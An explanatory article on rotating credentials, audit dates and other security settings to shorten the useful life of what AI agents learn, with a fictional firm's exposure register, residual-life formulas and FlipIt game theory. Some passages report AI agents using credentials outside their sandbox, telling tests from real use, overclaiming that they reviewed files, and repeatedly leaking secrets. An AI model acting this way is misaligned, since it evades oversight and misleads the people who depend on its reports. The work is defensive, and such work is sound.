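# Rotating security configurations to shorten the useful life of what an AI has learned

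## What an AI learns about a system's defences, and why it can matter later

In computer security, rotation means replacing a password, key or other security setting with a new one and disabling the old one. Organisations rotate on a schedule, when an employee leaves, and after a suspected leak. In each case, the main aim is to make the old setting useless to anyone who learned it.

Rotating security configurations has gained another use since companies began letting AI agents work inside their computer systems. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files and change settings. During ordinary work it learns a good deal about an organisation's defences, and some of that stays true long after the work ends. Rotation limits the damage the AI could do with this knowledge, even if nobody can verify how it would use it. Most of the evidence on how well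 this works comes from older research on human intruders and rule-breakers in computer security, the economics of inspection and game theory, and some of it applies to an AI better than the rest.

### An ordinary job

A firm might move its customer database and a dozen smaller services from machines in its own building to rented cloud servers. AI agents already do this sort of work. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its newest models, reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

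The agent has to log in to the old machines, copy the data, set up the new machines, point every program at its new address and check that nothing has broken. While doing this, it comes across four kinds of security information.

The most obvious kind is credentials, which are passwords, keys, tokens or certificates that grant access to whoever presents them. Using a working credential therefore takes no skill. The agent needs the database password to copy the database, and an account key to create servers. It will probably also see credentials it does not need, since a configuration file often holds several.

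An AI can't migrate a network without learning its layout: which machines exist, their addresses, which of them accept connections from which others, and where the backups are. An intruder who knows the layout still needs a way to get in, but can skip searching the network, which tends to produce activity that defenders can detect.

Monitoring rules determine what the firm's systems record and what sets off an alert. The agent reads them because the monitoring has to move too, and because the staff want to avoid hundreds of false alarms over the weekend of the move. Audit schedules set when a person or a program checks the system, such as a nightly scan, a quarterly access review, or an outside auditor's visit in March. The agent finds these schedules in calendars and lists of scheduled jobs, or somebody mentions the auditor's visit so that the move does not clash with it.

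None of this requires anyone to have bad intent. An exposure is any occasion on which the AI could read such an item, whether or not anyone knows that the AI used it. The definition is broad because a log may show that the agent opened a forty-line file, but not which of those lines, if any, will matter later.

### After the session closes

When the move is over, an administrator ends the session and clears the agent's context, so a new session starts without it. The context is the text the model works from: its instructions, the files it has read, and the output of its commands. The same instance of the model can draw on all of it while the session runs, which may be days for a long job.

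Clearing the context does not clear three other places where information can remain. One is saved notes, which products often call memory. Because a context has a limited size, many agents write notes for later sessions to load. On a week-long migration, those notes might well include the address of the backup server and the name of the file with the database password in it. The agent's next session reads them, and another copy of the model can too if the firm lets several agents share notes. Copies of a model do not share a context, so what one of them has read reaches the others only through notes, files or training.

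What the agent learned can also remain in logs and files, including the session transcript, the command history, the configuration files it wrote and the tickets it closed. Some of these records are held outside the firm. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic retains data from its newest models for 30 days for safety monitoring, except for customers who qualify for a no-retention arrangement. Some saved conversations contain working secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a search of people's coding conversations with chatbots for API keys, the credentials that one program presents to another. The researchers inspected 209 conversations by hand and found real secrets in 111. They withheld the list because some of the keys were still in use.

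Any later agent with permission to read the logs can use the information in them. So can a person who steals the logs or has access they shouldn't have. If a transcript contains a password, that person can use it regardless of the AI's aims or behaviour.

The last place is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. In normal use they do not change while an agent works, so the migration by itself leaves no trace in them. But if someone later trains a model on transcripts of the agent's work, that model may retain what they contained. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that platforms or agents may collect users' private code, prompts and execution traces without authorisation, and that developers may then train on them. They cite one user's allegation that the coding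 tool ZCode uploaded complete version histories to the cloud without clear consent. Such histories can contain passwords that programmers have since deleted from their code.

The deferred risk is the chance of harm after the task ends, made possible by what the AI learned during it. Its size depends on which of these places still hold the knowledge, who can reach them, and how long each item stays true.

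### Working keys in training data

The best-known evidence on whether a model's weights could contain a working password comes from Truffle Security, a company that makes a scanner for leaked secrets. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company downloaded the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public snapshot of the web that developers use to train many language models. The archive held 400 terabytes of data and 2.67 billion pages. The scanner tried each candidate secret against the service it belonged to, and counted only those that let it log in.

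It found 11,908, which appeared on a total of 2.76 million pages, and 63% of the 11,908 appeared on more than one page. A single key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times.

That is a count of live keys in training data, and a model does not retain everything it trains on, but it does retain some things exactly. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with first demonstrating, in 2021, that language models can reproduce stretches of their training text word for word. Repetition makes this more likely, so the WalkScore figure matters more than it first appears to.

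Zhao's team tested directly whether keys in training data end up in a model's weights. They trained three open models on code containing valid keys, 100 from each of five providers, then tried to recover the keys using only the models' output. On average they recovered between a third and a half, though the rate ranged from 5 to 65 in 100 depending on the provider. They then tested three models already in public use, including GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and obtained keys that matched code published on GitHub. For ethical reasons they did not try those keys, so some or all may no longer have worked.

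So weights can hold working keys, at least in the laboratory, and deployed models hold real keys, though none of these studies showed that a key in a deployed model still worked. Given nearly 12,000 live keys in a single crawl, it would be surprising if no deployed model held a working one. A successor model is presumably less likely to retain a firm's own database password, which might occur in a handful of transcripts rather than on thousands of web pages. Either way, removing one string from a trained model is hard, but a key that its service no longer accepts does no harm wherever it is stored.

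### Why exposure counts as a leak

When Truffle Security finds an exposed secret, its policy is to help the owner revoke it, or make it stop working before it would have expired, even without proof of abuse. After the crawl study, the company approached the vendors whose customers had lost the most keys, and Leon reports that together they revoked or replaced several thousand.

The case for treating an AI's exposures in the same way is that the firm can work out roughly what the AI could read, but not what the AI, another copy or a successor would do with the knowledge. With a human contractor, the firm might rely on references and the threat of a lawsuit. The nearest substitute for an AI is testing. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that models now more often distinguish a test from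 real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

If changing an item now would remove the risk of later misuse entirely, the change is worth making whenever *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that someone misuses the item later, *L* is the loss if they do, and *c* is the cost of the change. If a password costs $50 of staff time to replace and guards against a $1 million loss, replacing it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 in 20,000. The firm can therefore have reason to replace the password even if it does not think the AI is malicious, as long as it cannot rule out a probability that small.

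An obvious objection is that most models never misuse what they see, and that a firm which treats every task as a break-in will constantly be changing its configurations. Decent evidence supports this. In its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than any independent goal of the model's. Its monitoring found no long-running deception. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

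Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put recent Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Most scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
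|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The newest model, Mythos 5.2, left the outside credentials alone about 97 times in 100, even when the task all but demanded otherwise (bottom row), which gives some support to the view that rotation is excessive. But Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line, failed to leave them alone 39% of the time (top row), more than twelve times the rate for Mythos 5.2. A firm using Mythos 5 for its migration could hardly have guessed that figure from watching the migration go smoothly. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 also calls for caution, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

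The figures also record what a model did with a credential to complete its current task, which is slightly different from deferred risk. None of them tracks a credential for a month to see whether it appears in another session. The rates are also per occasion, so even a rate just below 0.01% allows up to 100 unwanted actions in a million completions, and a busy set of agents could reach that many completions. The objection is a good reason to start with the items that would do the most damage and are easiest to change, but it doesn't bring *p* to zero, and it doesn't apply to the thief with the transcript.

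### Kerckhoffs's principle

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces the advice to assume that the other side knows your system to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six requirements for a military cipher in 1883. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The third was partly that the keys must be easy to change. Cryptographers now say that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that its designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also gives a broader reading, in which every secret is a place where security can break, so a system should have few secrets and each should be easy to replace.

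Credentials suit rotation well because staff can replace them quickly. Network layout suits it badly because moving a dozen services to new addresses is a project. A firm that is safe only as long as the AI does not know the layout therefore depends on a secret it cannot quickly replace. Some knowledge is worse still because it never goes out of date. A useful question for the firm in the example is whether it would be safe if the AI had read everything and the staff then changed only the keys.

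Monitoring and surprise audits need some secrecy, but a firm can let the rule be known if it keeps the draw secret. The rule is the procedure that picks settings or audit times at random, and the draw is what it picked this time. Suppose the firm has 100 servers and its rule is to choose ten at random every Monday and audit them that week. An AI that has read the rule knows that any given server has a one in ten chance of an audit each week, and a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of at least one audit in four weeks. It can learn nothing more from the rule. If it also reads the draw, it knows which ninety servers nobody will audit before next Monday.

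In Kerckhoffs's terms, the rule is the system and the draw is the key. The firm can let the rule become known, provided its odds are good enough to deter or catch misuse, and has to protect only the draw. If the draw gets out, the firm can re-randomise by making a new draw, after which knowledge of the old one no longer helps. This works only if the AI cannot predict the next draw. Many programs compute random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and an agent that has read the seed and the program could work out every Monday's draw in advance, so the seed needs the same protection as a password.

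If an auditor always comes in March, there is no random choice of date to keep secret. Moving the visit to April makes knowledge of the old date useless, but the next agent can read the new fixed date in the calendar.

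## Listing what was exposed and estimating how long it stays useful

Before changing anything, the firm needs an exposure register. This lists everything an AI could have learned on a task and the shelf life of each item, meaning how long it stays true and usable. Staff can draft most of the register before the task starts, because they set the agent's permissions, and complete it from the records afterwards.

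### Records to build it from

The account's permissions give the longest list, covering every file, database and calendar the agent could open. The log of tool calls is narrower and records each command the agent ran, each file it requested, and what came back. Databases, cloud accounts and password stores also keep their own access logs, which can include reads by programs the agent started.

Anyone reviewing the tool calls needs a rule for what counts as reading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts content as read when a tool call brings it into the agent's context. If a search returns one line of a file, that line counts as read even if the agent never opened the file, but seeing only the file's name does not count. This rule suits a register well because a single line is enough to expose a password.

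Tool calls can still give an incomplete record, because a program that the agent starts may open files without printing anything to the transcript. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions both as transcripts and as traces of what the agent's tools asked the operating system to do. Their detectors for malicious sessions generally worked best with both records, because each held evidence that the other lacked. They were detecting attacks, not listing exposures, but a register drawn from only one kind of record would have the same gaps.

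Agents give poor accounts of their own work, so asking an agent what it read is not a reliable shortcut. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their tool-call logs across 5,851 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. These sessions were all programming work, and any report will be shorter than the log, but a register built from such reports would be missing most of its entries.

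Agents also claim to have read files they haven't. Smyth's team asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their contexts. In 67.9% of runs, the agent failed to read every file, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final answer either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that some files were unread. For a register, omitting a file the agent did read is much worse than listing one it didn't, which only adds an unnecessary entry.

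Staff can use an agent's account to add entries to the list of what was exposed, but never to remove them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a settings file, which also held production passwords and a credential for the human resources system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. It eventually admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. That was good advice, but a session without such a warning would not have been evidence that the passwords were safe.

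### Why everything readable counts as learned

A list of everything the agent could read will be far longer than a list of what it did read. The shorter list is enough if the logs are complete, because the agent learns nothing from a file that no person or tool put into its context. But it is hard to prove that logs are complete, and organisations that have dealt with human intruders have mostly not relied on that assumption.

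CircleCI, a company that builds and tests software for its customers, stores the secrets those builds need. In December 2022 an intruder copied many of them. CircleCI told customers to assume that someone had accessed any secrets they had stored there, and said it could not tell whether anyone had used them to enter other companies' systems. Cloudflare made the same assumption after its own breach.

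The UK's Ministry of Justice, a CircleCI customer, reports in *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) that some of the accounts it had given CircleCI could read every secret in their part of the ministry's cloud platform, and that teams had shared accounts between parts. The exposure was therefore wider than staff first thought, and they decided to rotate every secret in the cluster. Similarly, if an agent can read a credential, the register also has to cover everything that credential gives access to.

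An early list of what was exposed can quickly prove too narrow. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from Drift, a Salesloft product, to take data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that Salesloft had indicated customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, they advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised.

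What an AI can read includes things that people believe they have deleted. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository, some of them in old versions of files. In every run where the AI agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a cloud key that had been in the files for only one saved version.

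The logs are still useful for deciding what to change first. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected and then began a broader precautionary rotation, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A firm can likewise mark the items that the logs show the agent read and change those first.

### An example register

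Penrow is a fictional parcel company with 200 machines on its network. It had an AI agent spend three weeks rebuilding the system that installs new software on them. The agent could read 60 access tokens, a map of the 200 machines, the coming quarter's audit dates and the source code of the system it was rebuilding. It could also read a setup file containing a copy of a key that the manufacturer had permanently built into a chip inside Penrow's parcel scanners. The scanners accept only software updates that carry a code made with that key.

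| Item | Where it persists | Can Penrow change it? | Residual life | Relearning time | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 access tokens | Transcript, agent's notes, settings files | Yes, within hours | 45 days on average | Minutes | Deployment, customer database, backups |
| Map of 200 hosts | Transcript, agent's notes, staff wiki | Partly, over months | 18 months on average | 2 days | Connections between all services |
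| One quarter's audit dates | Transcript, shared calendar | Yes, within a day | Up to 90 days | Minutes | Auditors' plans, surprise |
| Deployment source code | Transcript, code repository | Slowly, by rewriting it | Years | Hours | Every software release |
| Key fixed in a chip | Transcript, setup file, scanners | No, short of buying new scanners | Life of the scanners | None, as it never changes | Scanner updates |

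Staff can use the second column to see who might learn the item next. An item can reach later agents through notes and logs, and it can also spread through the agent's own work. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes credentials that stay in an agent's context after one task and appear in a document it writes for the next.

Residual life is the shelf life left at the moment of exposure. The figures in the table assume that nobody changes the item early. Relearning time is how long the agent would need to learn the new setting after a change, given the access it still has. The last column should list the kinds of misuse that depend on the item and the programs that would break if Penrow changed it.

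### Working out the residual life

Penrow replaces its tokens every 90 days, so when an agent reads one at a random moment, the token has an average of 45 days left, as shown in the table's top row. This average is easy to guess for a fixed cycle, but it is longer than most people expect if the intervals between changes vary.

Let X be the interval between one change and the next. Over a long run of intervals X₁, X₂, … Xₙ, a random moment is more likely to land in a long interval than a short one, simply because the long one covers more of the calendar. The chance of landing in interval i is Xᵢ divided by the sum of all the intervals. Every moment within the interval is equally likely, so on average half of it, Xᵢ/2, remains. Multiplying these two quantities and adding up over all the intervals gives the sum of the Xᵢ² divided by twice the sum of the Xᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom by n turns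 both sums into averages:

mean residual life = E[X²] / (2E[X])

Here E means the average. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni, 2021) derives the formula for a passenger who arrives at a bus stop at random. Commuters have been familiar with the effect for a while, and *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) translates an essay by the physicist Torahiko Terada, who timed trams in Tokyo to study it.

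For a fixed cycle of 90 days, the formula gives 90²/180, or 45 days. If Penrow alternated between intervals of 30 and 150 days, the average interval would still be 90, but E[X²] would be 11,700 and the mean residual life would be 65 days.

With memoryless intervals, the chance of a change tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last change was. If the intervals average 90 days, that chance is about 1 in 90 every day. E[X²] is then 2 × 90², so the mean residual life is 90 days, twice as long as for the fixed cycle, even though both average the same number of changes a year.

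*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) points out that changing a system's configuration loses its advantage if an attacker can predict the changes. A new token's value is random, though, even if the replacement date is predictable, so someone who knows the date knows when the old token will expire but not what will replace it.

Pal and colleagues also write the formula as (E[X]/2) × (1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Any irregularity adds to the residual life, and an occasional forgotten change adds a great deal. Suppose staff replace a key after 30 days nine times out of ten, but one time in ten they forget and replace it after 1,000 days. The average interval is 127 days, and the mean residual life is 397 days.

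People often forget to revoke leaked credentials. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* cites GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the leaked secrets the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Many of the credentials that agents use have no expiry date to disable them when people forget. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. The analysis found that 53% of the servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

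The formula is for planning, when nobody knows exactly when an agent will read something. Once the logs record the dates, staff can count the days directly. If Penrow changed a token on 1 March and the agent read it on 20 March, the token has a residual life of 71 days on a 90-day cycle. If Penrow instead changes its tokens as soon as the task ends, a token the agent read three days before finishing has a residual life of three days.

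### The chance of misuse before the next change

To see the effect of those differences, suppose there is a 1% chance each day (an invented figure) that the agent, a later model or a thief with the transcript tries to misuse the token. An attempt matters only if it comes while the token still works.

If a token has t days left and the daily rate of attempts is r, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 1 − e^(−rt). At a daily rate of 1%, the chance is about 3% for a token with three days left and about 97% for one left unchanged for a year.

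Suppose attempts come at a rate r of 0.01 a day. On a fixed cycle of T days, the time left before the next change could be anything from 0 to T, so the chance that an attempt comes first is an average over that range, 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). For a 90-day cycle, this is 34%. (Putting the average time left, 45 days, into the simpler formula 1 − e^(−rt) gives 36%, which is slightly too high.) If the intervals between changes are instead memoryless and average 90 days, the chance is 0.01/(0.01 + 1/90), or 47%.

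| Daily chance of an attempt | Change at end of task, 3 days left | Fixed 90-day cycle | Memoryless, averaging 90 days | No change for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4% | 8% | 31% |
| 1% | 3% | 34% | 47% | 97% |
| 10% | 26% | 89% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

When attempts are rare, as in the 0.1% row, the chance is close to the daily rate multiplied by the mean residual life. Halving the residual life then halves the risk, so Penrow can tell without knowing the rate that changing tokens at the end of the task is about 15 times safer than leaving them to the 90-day cycle. When attempts are frequent, the ordinary cycles hardly help, and even three days leaves a lot of time for an attempt.

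The rate can be far above 10% a day for a secret that has leaked in public. Help Net Security reports that in a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched public code, found a working secret and began taking data from the victim's cloud key store five minutes after the search started. Any secret leaked in public therefore needs revoking at once. A token that appears only in Penrow's private transcript is a much less likely target, though nobody has measured how much less.

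Residual life also limits how long misuse can continue once it starts. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker obtained a key through an exposed agent dashboard at METR, which evaluates AI models. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in model credits, or roughly $29,000 a day.

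Three days may be optimistic for a large organisation. CircleCI needed a week to replace its customers' GitHub tokens, and the Ministry of Justice took 673 hours, about four weeks, to finish its repairs. At 1% a day, there would be a 24% chance of an attempt before the last secret was changed at four weeks. The ministry limited this risk by working in phases, beginning with the accounts CircleCI had used. Penrow has an advantage over both because it knows when its agent will finish and can prepare the replacements in advance.

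All of these figures assume that attempts come at a steady rate, regardless of the schedule. An AI that meant to misuse a token and knew when it would expire could act sooner. Changing tokens at the end of a task would then move some attempts into the task itself. That is still an improvement if staff are watching the agent while it works, but the 3% figure would be too low.

### When the AI stays in place

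Penrow might keep using its agent to run the new system. Each change then makes the agent's knowledge outdated only until it learns the new setting. If T is the interval between changes and ρ is the relearning time, the agent's knowledge is current for a fraction (T − ρ)/T of the time. If ρ is at least T, the knowledge is never current.

Suppose Penrow gave its hosts new addresses every 30 days and the agent needed two days to map them again. The agent would have a correct map for 28 days in every 30, or 93% of the time. With new addresses every three days, that would fall to 33%. Penrow could also reach 33% by keeping the 30-day interval and restricting the agent's access so that mapping took 20 days. Restricting access may well be the better option, since each address change takes staff time and can cause outages.

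An agent often relearns changed credentials almost immediately. TechRadar's coding assistant read the same settings file in session after session, so putting new passwords in that file would have protected them only until the next session. If an agent needs an hour to find a new token and the token changes every 30 days, the agent has the current token 99.9% of the time. Penrow should therefore remove the agent's access to the settings file before changing the tokens, because otherwise the agent may read the new ones.

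The fraction leaves out the time the misuse takes. If the misuse takes m days and fails if the setting changes before it finishes, the agent has to start at least m days before the next change. The fraction of the time in which it could usefully start is then (T − ρ − m)/T. This is zero if the setting changes every three days (T = 3), relearning takes two days (ρ = 2) and the misuse takes one day (m = 1).

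A simulation in *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (Qian, Fu and Zhu, 2020) supports the idea that changes can help even against an attacker who relearns quickly. Moving target defence means repeatedly changing a system's addresses, layout or software variants so that what an attacker learned goes out of date. In the simulation, the defender moved intrusion detectors at random around a 20-node network, while an attacker who could scan for them before every step tried to reach a target without meeting one. The attacker's success rate still generally fell as the detectors moved more often, because a detector could move while the attacker was acting on the last scan.

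Moving the detectors every five steps was an exception. It left the defender worse off than never moving them, because a move sometimes freed an attacker who was stuck. The benefit of moving detectors also almost disappeared when the attacker started fewer than three steps from the target. In Penrow's case, an agent that can already log in to the customer database is one step away, so moving other parts of the network would achieve very little.

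### Items that are dangerous together

So far the register has treated each item separately, but many kinds of misuse need several items at once. Penrow can block these by changing any one of the items they need. If any one of several items is enough for a misuse, Penrow has to change them all.

*A Framework for Moving Target Defense Quantification* (Connell, Albanese and Venkatesan, 2017) gives an example in which an attacker can compromise a database in two ways. One is a malicious database command, which requires knowing the software version and the network address. The other is an attack on the program's memory, which requires knowing the address and the memory layout. With defences in place, the attacker learns the version with probability 0.25, the address with probability 0.75 and the layout with probability 0.5.

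If an attack needs two independent pieces of knowledge, their probabilities multiply. That gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 for the database command and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.38 for the memory attack. Adding these would double-count the cases in which both attacks are possible, so Connell's team subtracts 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.5 and gets a probability of 0.47 that at least one is possible.

Hiding the address would help most, because both attacks require it. Hiding it completely would reduce the total from 0.47 to zero, while hiding only the version would leave 0.38 and hiding only the layout would leave 0.19.

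Multiplying the probabilities is less reliable for an AI than for the attacker Connell's team had in mind. It assumes the attacker has to discover each fact separately, and the team advises against treating two facts as separate if one method reveals both. An AI agent may find the address, the software version and a password in a single settings file. Penrow can still use the rule about what to change, because it doesn't depend on those probabilities.

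Staff at Penrow work through the misuses they can think of:

- Twelve of the 60 tokens open the customer database, and any one of them is enough. Penrow has to change all twelve.
- Reaching the backups takes the backup server's address and any one of three tokens. Penrow can move that one server or change the three tokens.
- Sending a false update to the scanners over the network takes the chip key, an understanding of the deployment code and the one token that can publish updates. Changing that token is enough.
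- The audit dates open nothing by themselves. Together with any working token, they would help someone choose a time when a misuse is likely to go unnoticed.

When any one of several exposed items is enough for a misuse, staff must replace all of them to block it. If staff have a 95% chance of replacing each token properly, and mistakes are independent, they have a 54% chance of getting all twelve database tokens right and a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. If a misuse needs three items together, changing any one of them blocks it, so staff who try to change all three with the same reliability fail to block it about once in 8,000 attempts.

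Every misuse on Penrow's list requires a token, and tokens are the items Penrow can change most easily. If it ends the agent's access and then replaces all 60 tokens, it blocks every misuse on the list without moving 200 hosts, rewriting the deployment system or buying new scanners. It should also draw new audit dates, which takes little effort and limits the damage if somebody misses a token.

This depends on the list being complete. If a scanner also accepted updates through a cable, anyone in the depot who had the chip key and knew the update format could install a false update without a token. Penrow would have nothing it could quickly change to stop them.

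## Deciding how often to change things

Penrow, a fictional parcel company, could replace its access tokens on a fixed timetable, at random times, or after every task that let an AI read them.

Scheduled changes work even if nobody notices an exposure. If a token leaks in April without anyone knowing, the change due in June still makes it useless. Changes at random times have the same advantage and are also hard to predict. Under either policy, though, the change may come months after the exposure, because the exposure doesn't trigger it.

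Changing tokens after each exposure is quick, but only if somebody notices the exposure, so it won't work for many human break-ins. *FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, cites a 2015 estimate by Microsoft's chief executive that successful attacks go undetected for over 200 days on average. An AI agent is easier to handle because Penrow gives it access, knows when its task ends and keeps a register of what it could read.

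This policy needn't take more work either. If Penrow gives agents four tasks a year and replaces the tokens when each task ends, it makes about as many changes as it would on a 90-day timetable, but exposed tokens usually stop working much sooner.

Penrow will still miss some exposures, and an agent that stays in place can keep reading new tokens. For those cases, Penrow needs to decide how often to make changes without waiting for a reason. Most of the research on this question is game theory, based on mathematical models and simulations of human attackers, so it's more useful for identifying which factors matter than for setting exact intervals.

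### FlipIt

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FLIPIT*, describe a game in which two players secretly take the same resource from each other. Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra (2016), in *When to Reset Your Keys*, report that the laboratory of the security company RSA proposed it in response to an attack on RSA itself.

Suppose the resource is one of Penrow's tokens. Penrow moves by replacing it, and the attacker moves by learning the current one. Whoever moved last controls the token. Neither player can see the other's moves, and each finds out who had control only by moving.

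Each move has a cost, measured in days of control, which is k₀ for Penrow and k₁ for the attacker. If k₁ is 10, learning the token costs the attacker as much as 10 days of control are worth. Penrow moves α₀ times per day and the attacker moves α₁ times per day, so if Penrow makes a change every 20 days, α₀ = 1/20. Each player's benefit is the fraction of the time it has control, minus its moves per day times its cost per move.

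In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. Suppose Penrow moves at least as often as the attacker (α₀ ≥ α₁). Penrow's intervals last 1/α₀ days and the attacker's last 1/α₁, so the attacker moves at most once between two changes, and does so with probability α₁/α₀. Its move is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average it then has control for half the interval. Its share of the time is therefore α₁/(2α₀), and its benefit is

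β₁ = α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁ = α₁(1/(2α₀) − k₁)

The bracketed term is the attacker's net gain from one move, which is half an interval of control minus the cost of the move. If it is negative, the attacker does best not to play. This happens when α₀ > 1/(2k₁), that is, when Penrow's interval is shorter than 2k₁ days. The attacker would still lose by moving faster than Penrow, because the extra moves cost just as much and add less control.

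If learning a new token takes the attacker effort worth 10 days of control, it only breaks even when the defender changes the token every 20 days, because each move gains it 10 days on average. Any shorter interval deters it. If AI reduces that effort to the equivalent of one day of control, the interval has to be shorter than two days.

Penrow loses ten times as much if it makes ten times as many changes. If it loses the equivalent of half a day of control with each change, changing the token every 20 days uses up 2.5% of the value of control, and changing it every two days uses up 25%. If it loses the equivalent of five days with each change, changing the token every two days loses two and a half times the value of control.

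Deterrence is therefore not always worthwhile. Van Dijk's team work out the best rate for a defender whose attacker knows that rate and responds to it. Deterring the attacker is best when k₁ is at least about 0.54 times k₀. Below that, the best rate drops to k₁/(8k₀²). With k₀ = 5 and k₁ = 1, that is one change every 200 days, which leaves Penrow in control of its token only 5% of the time.

The more easily an AI can relearn a configuration, the more often Penrow needs to change it, up to the point where changes are hardly worth the effort. Penrow can move that point by automating its changes so that they take less work, or by making the new token harder to find.

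### Attackers who notice the changes

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the attacker can't see when Penrow makes its changes, regular intervals work better than random ones with the same average. A fixed cycle gives the shortest residual life for the same reason.

The result is different if the attacker also learns from each move when the last change took place. If changes follow a fixed timetable, it can work out the other dates from that one, move just after each change, and have control nearly all the time. With changes every 20 days, each move gives it about 20 days of control for effort worth 10. To deter it, Penrow has to make changes more often than every k₁ days, where k₁ is 10, or one if AI has reduced the effort of a move to one day's worth of control.

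Making changes at random times removes much of this advantage. If the intervals are memoryless, knowing when the last change happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Suppose changes come every 20 days on average, and a move must gain the attacker 10 days of control to break even. By the formulas in *FLIPIT*, the attacker then does best to move about every 34 days, which gives it control 48% of the time, compared with nearly 100% under a fixed timetable. Deterring the attacker completely still requires changes every 10 days on average.

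Simulations by the same team found that it was better to wait a fixed time after each change and then a random time. If we read their time units as days, the simulations gave the attacker a cost of 10 days and the defender a cost of five. A fixed wait of 12 days followed by a random wait averaging about six was enough to deter the attacker, so the defender needed to make a change only about every 18 days.

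*Mitigating Covert Compromises*, by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, instead finds that a fixed timetable is better than a random one, and the best choice overall, even against an attacker who sees every change. It also finds that the defender should announce the timetable. In the paper's model, the attacker learns of each change immediately, without having to make a move, and then needs some time to get back in. Against a fixed timetable, the attacker's best plan is to start again at once or give up, so predicting the next change doesn't give it a better moment to start.

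The two results disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how an attacker learns of a change. Someone with an old Penrow token learns of a change as soon as a login fails, and trying the token takes almost no effort, though somebody may investigate the failed login. This is closer to what Laszka's team assume, so a regular timetable is reasonable for tokens. Unpredictability matters more for audits, because knowing the date is itself useful to an attacker.

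Their model also shows how relearning time and cost together determine how often to make changes. In a simple case, getting back in always takes ρ days and costs the attacker the equivalent of k₁ days of control. With changes every δ days, the attacker gets δ − ρ days of control per interval, so it gives up if δ is less than ρ + k₁. If relearning takes two days and costs the equivalent of 10 days of control, Penrow has to make changes more often than every 12 days to make the attacker give up. If AI reduces the time to an hour and the cost to one day of control, the limit is just over a day.

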